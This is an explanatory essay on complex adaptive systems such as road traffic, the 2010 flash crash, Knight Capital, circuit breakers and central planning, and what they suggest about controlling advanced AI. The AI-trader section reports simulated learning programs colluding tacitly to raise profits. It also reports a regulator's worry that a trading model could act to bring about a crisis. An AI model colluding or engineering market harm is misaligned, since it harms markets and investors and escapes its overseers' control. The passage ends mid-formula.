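# Complex Adaptive Systems That Humans Cannot Fully Control, and What They Imply About Controlling Advanced AI

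## The argument from complex systems and the terms it uses

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to attempts to steer them. Financial markets, ecosystems and companies are standard examples. People depend on such systems every day, though nobody fully understands or controls them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) warn that if people cannot control an economy, they should not expect to control an AI system as intricate as one. Others are reassured, because governments and regulators get results from these systems with only limited influence. Still others think AI is too different from an economy for either lesson to apply.

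In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006), the computer scientist John Holland gave the usual short definition: systems of many components that "adapt or learn as they interact". Holland (1993) had earlier listed economies, ecosystems, immune systems and the central nervous system as examples. Writers often include the climate too, though it fits the definition poorly because air and water do not learn.

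Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to infer from the behaviour of its parts. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Scholars disagree about what else the word should cover. In *Emergence*, a physicist's survey of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, as when a lump of gold is shiny though a single gold atom is not. McKenzie says nobody has established that an emergent property must also be unpredictable. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call behaviour emergent when a few large-scale variables are enough to predict it without the details of the parts. Economists forecast recessions this way, though imperfectly, using unemployment and interest rates rather than following every person in a country. The three write that such high-level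 descriptions "provide levers for control and design". A lever is a variable that people can change and that has a known effect on the system.

Emergence can therefore make a system harder to control, but it can also make control possible. McKenzie cites epidemics and economic instability as cases where a system's overall behavior surprises people and is hard to control, and those who doubt that AI is controllable usually have cases like these in mind. Yet without emergence nobody could steer an economy, because there would be no interest rate to adjust, only millions of people acting separately.

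A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. It is called negative if it damps a change and positive if it amplifies one, whether or not the result is desirable. A thermostat creates a negative loop when it switches off the heating in a warm room. A microphone held too close to its own loudspeaker creates a positive loop, which produces a howl.

### A wider road

Suppose a city widens a crowded motorway. At first, journeys are faster and use less fuel, so people who used to travel at another hour, by train, or not at all begin to drive at busy times. Their cars slow the road down again. Transport researchers call these additional cars induced traffic. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) concludes that the problem is as real as it was when a government committee described it more than thirty years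 ago.

Congestion acts as a negative feedback loop. More cars cause more delay, delay discourages driving, and traffic levels off when the last driver to join finds the trip barely worth the delay. Widening the road changes the level at which traffic settles but leaves the loop in place.

In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) estimated the elasticity of traffic to road space, which is the percentage by which the distance driven rises when the length of road lanes rises by one per cent. Earlier studies had generally put it between 0.3 and 0.7. But cities build roads where they expect traffic, so the traffic in those studies may have been causing the roads. To address this, Duranton and Turner predicted each city's stock of roads from explorers' routes between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network. Using data from 228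 US metropolitan areas over twenty years, they found an elasticity of about one for interstate highways, which means that doubling the lanes roughly doubles the traffic and leaves each lane about as full as before. The new driving came from residents, commercial vehicles and people who moved to the city, with surprisingly little diverted from other roads.

A positive feedback loop may also operate. Some of the new drivers used to take the bus, so the operator loses fares and cuts services or raises prices. More passengers then switch to cars, and the pressure to widen the road returns. Goodwin takes this "vicious circle" seriously, but there is less evidence for it than for induced traffic itself. Duranton and Turner found no sign that the amount of public transport in US cities affects how much people drive.

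A new road takes time to fill up, and the people who make new trips on it gain something from them. Goodwin points out that a road would fill instantly and benefit nobody only if all travellers stayed at home when the cost was very slightly above some level and all set out when it was very slightly below. Real people vary more than that. But the planners wanted less congestion, and drivers' responses undo much of that reduction, even though no driver intends to thwart the planners.

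### Complicated and complex

Most writers would call a jet engine complicated rather than complex, even though it has thousands of parts and takes years to learn. *Towards a Theory for Bio* (2016), a paper on modelling systems that combine physical and computing parts, defines a complicated system as one that demands "time and talent" to understand, and gives clockwork as the example. The organisation of such a system is deterministic and computable, and its components stay fixed, while those of a complex system can change as it runs. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper on AI regulation, Paz (2025) argues that a complex system is "different in kind, not degree", and that no amount of expertise will let an engineer analyse it into parts and control each one separately.

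The definitions in *Complex Systems* draw a less sharp line, allowing a gradual shift from one to the other and making the classification depend on how closely the observer looks. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed existing definitions, found none that all disciplines accept, and argued that some of the features usually listed are neither necessary nor sufficient.

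It is difficult to say what separates a jet engine from a complex system such as a city's traffic. Nobody could track every gas molecule inside the engine, but engineers do not need to, because pressure and temperature summarise the molecules well enough. These are emergent quantities, and Krakauer and colleagues observe that every engineered system relies on emergence in this way. Emergence therefore cannot be the difference. Adaptation is a better candidate, since turbine blades do not adapt to counteract the throttle. But the engine is also part of a larger system, including the airline, its mechanics and its regulators, that does adapt.

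### Four abilities that come apart

Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them by acting on a system. Full control would mean being able to bring the system to any chosen state and keep it there with certainty. Partial control is reliable influence, within limits, over some outcomes but not others. Engineers and mathematicians have stricter formal definitions, but these are enough to distinguish four things that people often confuse when they argue about complex systems: understanding a system, predicting it, steering it and stopping it.

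People can understand how a system works without being able to predict it accurately. Transport researchers know why new roads attract traffic, yet Goodwin reports that official forecasts from 1989 to 2025 systematically overestimated national traffic growth, with errors that started small and widened as each forecast aged. Prediction can also succeed without full understanding. McKenzie notes that physicists can reproduce the temperatures and pressures at which water freezes or boils, sometimes in impressive detail, with a model that simplifies each molecule to a rigid body carrying point charges.

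People can steer a complex system with only a rough understanding of its parts. In January 2025 New York began to charge vehicles for entering the southern part of Manhattan, and traffic there fell without anyone having to know why any particular driver stayed away. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, reports that 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, or about 73,000 fewer a day. The authority spends the toll revenue, so it has an interest in presenting the toll favourably. But *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), which used traffic data from Google Maps, also found that speeds in the zone rose, with effects that spilled over onto roads outside it.

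Being able to stop a system is also different from being able to influence it. Police can close a bridge in minutes but have little say over where its traffic goes next. A city can reduce its traffic with a toll but cannot halt it for a month, because its shops would run out of food. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what people mean by controlling machines, attributes a general form of this worry to the political theorist Langdon Winner, that people come to depend on a technology so heavily that they lose any real say over it, even if no machine outwits them.

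### The argument and three replies

With these terms in hand, the argument from complex systems is short.

1. People cannot fully understand or fully control complex adaptive systems.
2. Advanced AI is, or will become, a complex adaptive system.
3. Therefore people cannot fully control advanced AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The first premise is hard to dispute, but if "complex" simply means "hard to understand and control", it is true by definition and gives us no information about the world. The argument then depends entirely on the second premise. The standard for full control is also very high. Even a jet engine doesn't meet it, because engines occasionally break down and no engineer can guarantee that one won't.

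The second premise has two readings. On one, the system is the AI model itself. Krakauer and colleagues class large language models, the programs behind chatbots, with organisms, brains and economies, as systems that adapt or learn by drawing structure from a complex environment; some machine-learning researchers argue from the same likeness that ordinary engineering will not make neural networks safe. On the other reading, the system is AI together with the firms that sell it, the people who use it and the officials who regulate it. This is Paz's version. A regulator sorts products into risk categories, developers design products to fall into the lighter ones, and the harm turns up somewhere the regulator is not looking. That reading is easier to defend, but it concerns control over an industry more than control over a machine. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim,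 that control of advanced AI is impossible in principle, which needs proofs where this argument needs only a likeness.)

Some critics accept the conclusion but are not troubled by it, because people live tolerably with systems they do not control. In 2001, by Duranton and Turner's figures, the average American household spent 161 person-minutes a day in a passenger vehicle. Americans rank commuting among their least enjoyable activities, yet their cities continue to function. But the evidence for this reply comes from systems whose failures people survived, so it is of little use in judging a system whose failures might be much worse.

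A second group of critics stresses that people do partly steer these systems. The New York toll relieved the kind of congestion that new roads had failed to relieve, by changing the price of driving instead of the amount of road space. Paz is pessimistic about risk categories but still wants regulators to keep intervening, watch what each intervention does and revise it, without expecting any version to be final. This reply leaves out how long an effective intervention can take to arrive. The economist Anthony Downs proposed the law of highway congestion in 1962, but no American city charged drivers to enter its centre until New York did in 2025.

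The remaining reply is that people build AI, and so can control it in ways that nobody can control an ecosystem. Developers choose what a model trains on, and can copy it, test it before release and alter it afterwards. This reply has some merit and is probably the most important one. But people also build roads, and a road's design does not specify how drivers will behave. Developers train a model towards a target rather than specifying it part by part, and then have to investigate what they have made. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully.

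*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts an early account of the difficulty by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener reasoned that a program can learn to beat its own designer at a game if the legal moves are knowable, there is a clear way to score them, and the program can adjust its play to score higher. The essay also warns that anyone who assumes an opponent that adapts without limit and foresees every trap has already assumed that no defence can work, which makes the argument from complex systems, or any other argument, unnecessary.

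### Why "not fully controllable" does not mean "dangerous"

Even if all three replies fail, the conclusion does not say that advanced AI is dangerous. Nobody fully controls the traffic in Manhattan, and on most days the price of that is a late arrival. A rifle, by contrast, does almost exactly what its owner wants. To get from lack of control to danger, the argument needs a further premise, for example:

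4. Some of the outcomes that people cannot control in advanced AI would do grave harm before anyone could correct them.
5. Therefore advanced AI is dangerous.

In *Complexity and Governance*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach offers one way to reach such a premise. Wallach leaves open whether people can understand or manage complex systems well enough, but argues that if governments and companies cannot fully understand them and increasingly rely on them, for instance to run critical infrastructure, unforeseen crises will follow. Wallach lists five ways in which complex systems fail disastrously. Two of them, incompetent or dishonest staff and design flaws, also cause simple systems to fail. The other three are accidents that happen when nobody has done anything wrong, risks that people underestimate, and rare events that nobody foresaw.

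Some of Wallach's remedies reduce the danger without making the system easier to understand. For example, building a nuclear power plant far from homes leaves fewer people nearby when predictions about the reactor fail. Wallach expects such measures to prevent some disasters but "certainly not all of them". Premise 4 therefore needs evidence beyond the system's complexity, about what people hand over to AI, how quickly it acts and what it aims at.

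### Four questions for each system

The value of partial control varies between systems, and the answers to four questions account for most of the difference. The first question is what people can change to influence the system. In traffic, charging drivers turned out to reduce congestion better than adding road space, which had seemed the obvious approach.

The next factor is how fast the system responds compared with the people trying to steer it. A motorway takes years to plan and build, while delivery firms with satellite navigation reroute their vans almost at once. A controller who is slower than the system needs a method of control that works without constant adjustment.

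People can undo their mistakes with traffic, up to a point. Goodwin describes a collection of about a hundred cases in which cities removed road space, or lost it by accident, and the disruption was often smaller than people had feared. But it is harder to undo the growth of a suburb around a motorway.

The last question is whether the system works against its controller. Drivers frustrate a planner without thinking about the planner. Regulated companies go further, because they read the rules and look for gaps. Wiener's game-playing program goes further still, because it improves by learning which moves beat its human opponent.

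## Financial markets

Traders study the rules and one another's habits, and many use programs that trade within thousandths of a second. The price of a share emerges from all their orders. Prices pool so much scattered knowledge that some writers say markets are already superintelligent. No authority can reliably set a share's price at a chosen level, but exchanges and regulators can decide who may send orders, how far a price may move in a few minutes, and when all trading must stop. In the United States, most of these controls took their present form in the few years after the flash crash of May 2010.

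### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, each worth about $50,000. The E-mini is a future, an agreement to buy or sell later at a price fixed now, and its value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company owned shares and wanted protection in case they fell further. Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were growing scarce. Staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the next half hour in a joint report, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

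The company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. Such a rule normally keeps a big seller from swamping the market, but volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and hold very little for long, bought many of the first contracts and then resold them, often to one another. Every resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in one fourteen-second period and ended it with only about 200 more than they started with.

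Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between nearly identical assets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares, or funds that hold the shares in the index. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 standing offers to buy totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

At that moment an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, without a decision by any official. Stop Logic acts when a chain of waiting orders would move the price by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange does not match buyers with sellers until an auction sets a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied, then climbed. The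 fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 as the price rose. Duffy (2010), the CME's chairman, told the US Senate that the price ranged that hour from 1143.75 index points down to 1056, a drop of nearly 8 per cent.

The pause did not cover individual shares, where the worst disruption came afterwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors who had left instructions to sell automatically if a price dropped. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

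The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term tight coupling for links between parts so direct and fast that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Arbitrage had tightly coupled Chicago futures to New York shares, so a sale in one market led within minutes to a collapse in the prices of hundreds of securities. Buyers' programs were able to send new orders within five seconds, which is too little time for a person to work out what is happening.

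### The dispute over the cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before, which identified the account on each side of each trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded regularly, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5 per cent of what it had traded, and it stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They classed the sixteen busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for about 34 per cent of all volume before the crash.

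On 6 May these sixteen traded roughly as they had all week. They tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell, and the statistical relationship between prices and their holdings did not change during the crash. The slower intermediaries, who usually trade against the price, did change their pattern. The sixteen never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with the slower intermediaries, they held fewer than 6,000, compared with a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell further, the sixteen sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

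So the market could malfunction without any trading program malfunctioning. An inspector who had tested each program on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour the next day, but in the changed conditions that behaviour no longer produced an orderly market. This does not clear the fast traders, because passing contracts on quickly is harmless only as long as somebody else wants them. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause from their statistics, because prices and holdings influence each other. Their study also does not independently support the official account, since the regulators relied partly on an early version of it.

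The seller, Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame. It said in a statement, reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, that its trades made up 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. Duffy maintained that the CME's markets had functioned properly. The 1 per cent figure is about right, but it is a weak defence because a contract counts towards volume each time it changes hands. The order was more than twelve times what the intermediaries were prepared to hold.

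Others have explained the crash differently. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the seller never sent orders that execute immediately against standing offers. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do execute this way, and suggested that arbitrage between futures and the main index fund had broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal order flow hours before the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Most of these accounts could be true at once, because they differ mainly in which condition they call the cause. The five-second pause worked even though no one had established the cause.

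### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault occurred at a single firm, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Knight had updated the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault to a technician who copied the new code to only seven of eight servers and whose work nobody checked.

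The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and on the eighth server the switch still turned it on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and its trading helped push 75 stocks up or down by more than 5 per cent.

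Staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault to people who did not usually read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Technicians looked for the bug while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

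This was a failure in a complicated system more than a complex one. Engineers could trace every step afterwards, and the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented it. Knight lacked both an automatic way to halt the program and clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Its staff tried to understand the fault before stopping the system, which is the reverse of how Stop Logic works.

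### Halts, price bands and checks on orders

American regulators now rely on three main controls over trading, each acting at a different scale. The first, pre-trade risk checks, applies to individual brokers. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital, if its price or size looks like a mistake, or if it appears to duplicate another order. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and decided they complied, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned.

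Single shares have price bands under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down, which exchanges phased in from 2013. The scheme forbids trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5 per cent for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The price can still adjust to a real change in value, but it has to do so in steps.

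Exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, and revised them in 2012. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for fifteen minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops trading for another fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it for the rest of the day. The 7 and 13 per cent thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

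On 24 August 2015 the market-wide trading halt did not trigger because the index it relies on, the S&P 500, understated the fall in share prices. According to an SEC staff note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, S&P calculates the index from the latest price on each share's home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand when prices are volatile, and by 9:35 that morning it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. The index used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it never fell by more than 5.2 per cent, although the largest fund that tracks it was down 7.8 per cent.

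Meanwhile the price bands halted trading 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Arbitrageurs keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other. Nearly half of the underlying shares were not yet trading in New York, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices dropped sharply and set off the halts, which left arbitrageurs even less able to trade. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the SEC's study showed that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse. Safeguards that are sensible for one share can interfere with each other when hundreds of them operate at once.

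In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide halt took effect four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the halts "worked as intended" and appeared to calm the market without doing harm. The exchanges wrote that report with advice from large trading and investment firms, so they were evaluating their own rules. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The worst day was 16 March, when the halt began one second after the opening, before most of the index's shares had started trading on their home exchanges, and the index closed 12 per cent down.

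Some economists suspect that trading halts help to cause the falls that trigger them. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model of this "magnet effect" by Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors. Investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell, so when a halt looks close some of them sell early, which brings it closer. In futures data from 2013 to 2020, Chen's group found that volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached a trigger. Chen also saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts began in March 2020.

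The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, came to the opposite view in its own study of March 2020. It found that traders held back just before the halts and that prices were steadier and more informative afterwards, but four halts are a small sample. Chen's data cover more days, but bad news could both push the market towards a trigger and raise volatility, without any magnet effect. The clearest case of harm comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a halt with a trigger of only 5 per cent in a market that often moves that far. The halt was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

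American exchanges have made smaller fixes. While preparing a test in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20 per cent fall, and they agreed on a single plan. After March 2020, the CME began reopening stock-index futures five minutes before shares reopen, to give traders a reference price. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also asked S&P to have an independent organisation calculate the index separately.

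### The crisis of 2008

None of these controls would have prevented the 2008 financial crisis, which built up over years of orderly trading. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them in slices, arranged so that the safest slice lost money only after the others were worthless. Rating agencies gave many of the safest slices their highest grade, which depended on how likely large numbers of borrowers were to default together.

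A simple example shows how much the risk depends on whether borrowers default independently. Take 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and a slice that loses money only if at least 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in ten million. Now suppose that house prices fall in one year out of ten, and that the default rate is 32 per cent in those years and 2 per cent in the others. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a loss is about one in ten. Someone looking at records from the good years would have little way to tell which description was right.

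The physicist and fund manager Jean-Philippe Bouchaud argues in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents* that the probability of a rare event can depend so sharply on a model's settings that the probability is unknowable in practice, even when every rule of the model is known. He recommends giving up on precise forecasts and simulating many interacting traders and firms to discover what kinds of crisis are possible. Such simulations might have helped before 2008, though regulators would still have had to act on a scenario that most banks thought unlikely.

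When house prices fell, lenders could not tell which banks held the losses, so they stopped lending to many of them. The market-wide trading halt was not triggered in 2008. By Vereckey's account, it took effect only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, on 27 October 1997. The SEC banned short selling, a way of betting on a fall, in the shares of financial companies for about three weeks, but those shares kept falling. Governments eventually contained the panic with public money and central bank loans, but by then a deep recession was under way. A fifteen-minute pause is useful when prices no longer reflect what investors believe, but in 2008 investors were correcting beliefs that had been wrong.

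### AI traders

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules. Newer ones learn, and some firms are using language models in trading. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) cites a finding that 63 per cent of financial firms already use generative AI in some form. The paper classes these AI systems as complex adaptive systems and states that complex systems "lack controllability, observability", which makes them impossible to govern by the usual methods.

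Controllability and observability have exact meanings in engineering. Controllability is roughly full control, and a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. Stock markets were uncontrollable by that standard long before AI. Kurshan and colleagues still think some oversight is possible, since they propose four layers of it: automatic checks beside each model that act within milliseconds, controls across each firm, monitoring programs run by regulators, and outside audits. Their narrower and more defensible objection is to the way banks traditionally validate a model once and then review it at intervals. This assumes that the model will stay the same, but a model that keeps learning will change. Knight's review in 2011 suggests that this kind of assurance was unreliable even for ordinary code.

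A limit on order size works without any knowledge of how the trader makes decisions, so it applies equally to a person, a fixed program or a language model. But it misses harm that does not show up in orders or in a firm's total position. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several learning programs into a simulated market, each with the aim of making money. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which raised their profits.

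Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this happened. In some markets the programs learned to punish each other. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, the others also traded aggressively for a while, which made deviating unprofitable. In other markets the programs learned badly. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck would hardly ever try one again, and because all the programs made this mistake, they all ended up trading cautiously. The experiment used simple algorithms in an artificial market, so it does not show how common such behaviour is on real exchanges. If it does occur there, trading halts and price bands will not catch it, because prices need not jump. Competition law may not cover it either, since it usually requires an agreement.

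Financial authorities worry more about AI traders acting alike than about any one of them going wrong. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from large economies, warned in November 2024 that many firms depend on a few AI suppliers and that shared models and data could make their trades more alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. Kurshan and colleagues want regulators to require variety among the monitoring systems too, so that one successful attack cannot disable all of them.

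### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reported that the index was nearly 12 per cent below its 6 October record and linked the fall to the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, which investors expected to bring closer scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, also cited doubts about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. Much of the fall was a response to regulation that traders expected but officials had not yet introduced. This anticipation makes it hard for an authority to plan even the effects of its own decisions.

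The slide continued for weeks. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, fell by more than 4 per cent. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) called this an unwinding of the AI trade. Cutting interest rates was the obvious way to support share prices, but high inflation made that awkward. International Business Times' *Nasdaq Plunges 4.6% Before Dramatic Rebound* (2026) reported that inflation had strengthened expectations of higher rates.

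The safeguards built since 2010 were not designed for a decline like this. A market-wide halt requires the S&P 500 to fall 7 per cent from the previous day's close. A 5.5 per cent loss on the Nasdaq would be too small even if the rule followed that index. Because the calculation restarts each day, shares can lose an eighth of their value in a month, or half in a year, without triggering a halt. Regulators accept this because investors may have good reasons to think that AI companies are worth less than they were in October. An exchange can stop a runaway program, hold a share within a price band for a few minutes or close the market until the next morning, but buyers and sellers set the price again when trading resumes.

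## Inflation and the national economy

Buyers and sellers set the prices on a stock exchange. In the twentieth century, the Soviet Union and its allies tried to run whole economies by having officials decide what each factory would make and what its products would cost. Most of these countries gave up detailed planning around 1990. Nearly every country now has a central bank that tries to steer inflation, the average rate at which prices rise, mainly by changing one interest rate. This is a much narrower task than planning an economy, and the results have been mixed.

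### Central planning and scattered knowledge

The best-known argument against central planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that a single planner could work out the best use of a country's resources by logic if he had all the facts about those resources and everyone's wants, but that these facts are scattered among millions of people. Many concern a particular place and moment, such as an idle machine, a surplus in somebody's warehouse or a ship about to sail half empty. Officials cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important.

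Hayek thought that prices solved the problem. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive, so people who use it economise or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise. Almost none of them know what happened, and nobody has ordered them to do anything. In *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, the economist Samuel Bowles presents Hayek's paper as a founding text of complexity science.

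Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), argues that averages cannot replace the facts economists lack. Averages are enough for the gas in a jet engine, but in an economy it matters who deals with whom and what each of them knows. Economists can therefore make only "pattern predictions", like someone at a ball game who knows what kinds of moves to expect but not who will win. Hayek wanted governments to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape an object.

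The lecture also attacked the belief, held by many governments at the time, that they could secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. Hayek argued that economists trusted the link between spending and employment largely because they could measure both, and he predicted that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating.

### Could a computer do the planning?

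The Polish economist Oskar Lange, whom Hayek was answering in 1945, among others, had suggested that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would raise a price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand. By 1967 Lange thought computers had made this trial and error unnecessary. His answer to Hayek was now "so what's the trouble?", since he thought a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second. But he accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

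*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how long a computer would take to plan the Soviet economy. In 1983 that economy had about 12 million distinct products. A plan must also cover where each product is, and even a low figure of a thousand locations brings the total to 12 billion quantities. With the best general methods known in 2012, computing time grew roughly as the number of quantities to the power 3.5, so a thousand times as many quantities took about 30 billion times as long. A computer that could plan for 12 million quantities in one second, which was an optimistic assumption, would need about a thousand years for 12 billion.

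Computers and algorithms have improved since then. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, had already argued that planners could balance the equations by repeated approximation, because most products need few others as direct inputs. But faster computing does not stop factory managers from lying to planners about what they can produce, a problem for which Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy. Hayek conceded in 1974 that a computer could easily do the calculation once someone had the facts, but he doubted that anyone could collect them.

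AI might help to collect them. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI turns know-how that once existed only in people's heads into data that a head office can copy and use. Its basic model has a head office and two local managers. If the managers cannot pass on what they know, the firm does best when they own the local equipment, because ownership gives them more reason to put in effort. Once they can pass it on, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise without head office. If α is 0.2, joint direction must make the effort more than 60 per cent more valuable to meet this condition.

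Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, where managers at headquarters used live sales data to decide what each store would stock. But Walmart plans inside a market, so it can look up what its suppliers' rivals charge, and customers who dislike its choices can shop elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to survive where data are scarce or where a reply from the centre would come too late. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek's view to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle knowledge that never enters statistics. Tills and delivery records now capture some of that knowledge, but managers can still hide spare capacity when they have a reason to.

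*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two kinds of market in fifteen invented economies, and the planner scored better in all of them. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner, which knew what inputs each product needed while the firms did not. In a typical invented economy, about 41 per cent of industries had no firms.

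### One lever and a feedback rule

A central bank needs far less knowledge than a planner because it does not have to set individual prices, such as the price of tin. Hayek observed in 1945 that economic totals are much steadier than the details that make them up. He attributed this to people on the spot constantly adjusting, for example by finding another supplier at once when the usual one fails to deliver. A central bank leaves these adjustments to them.

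The US central bank, the Federal Reserve or Fed, steers the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When it raises that rate, other loans become more expensive, people and firms borrow and spend less, and sellers find it harder to put up prices. The full effect on inflation usually takes a year or more. The economist John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a simple formula for setting the rate, which economists now call the Taylor rule:

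r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

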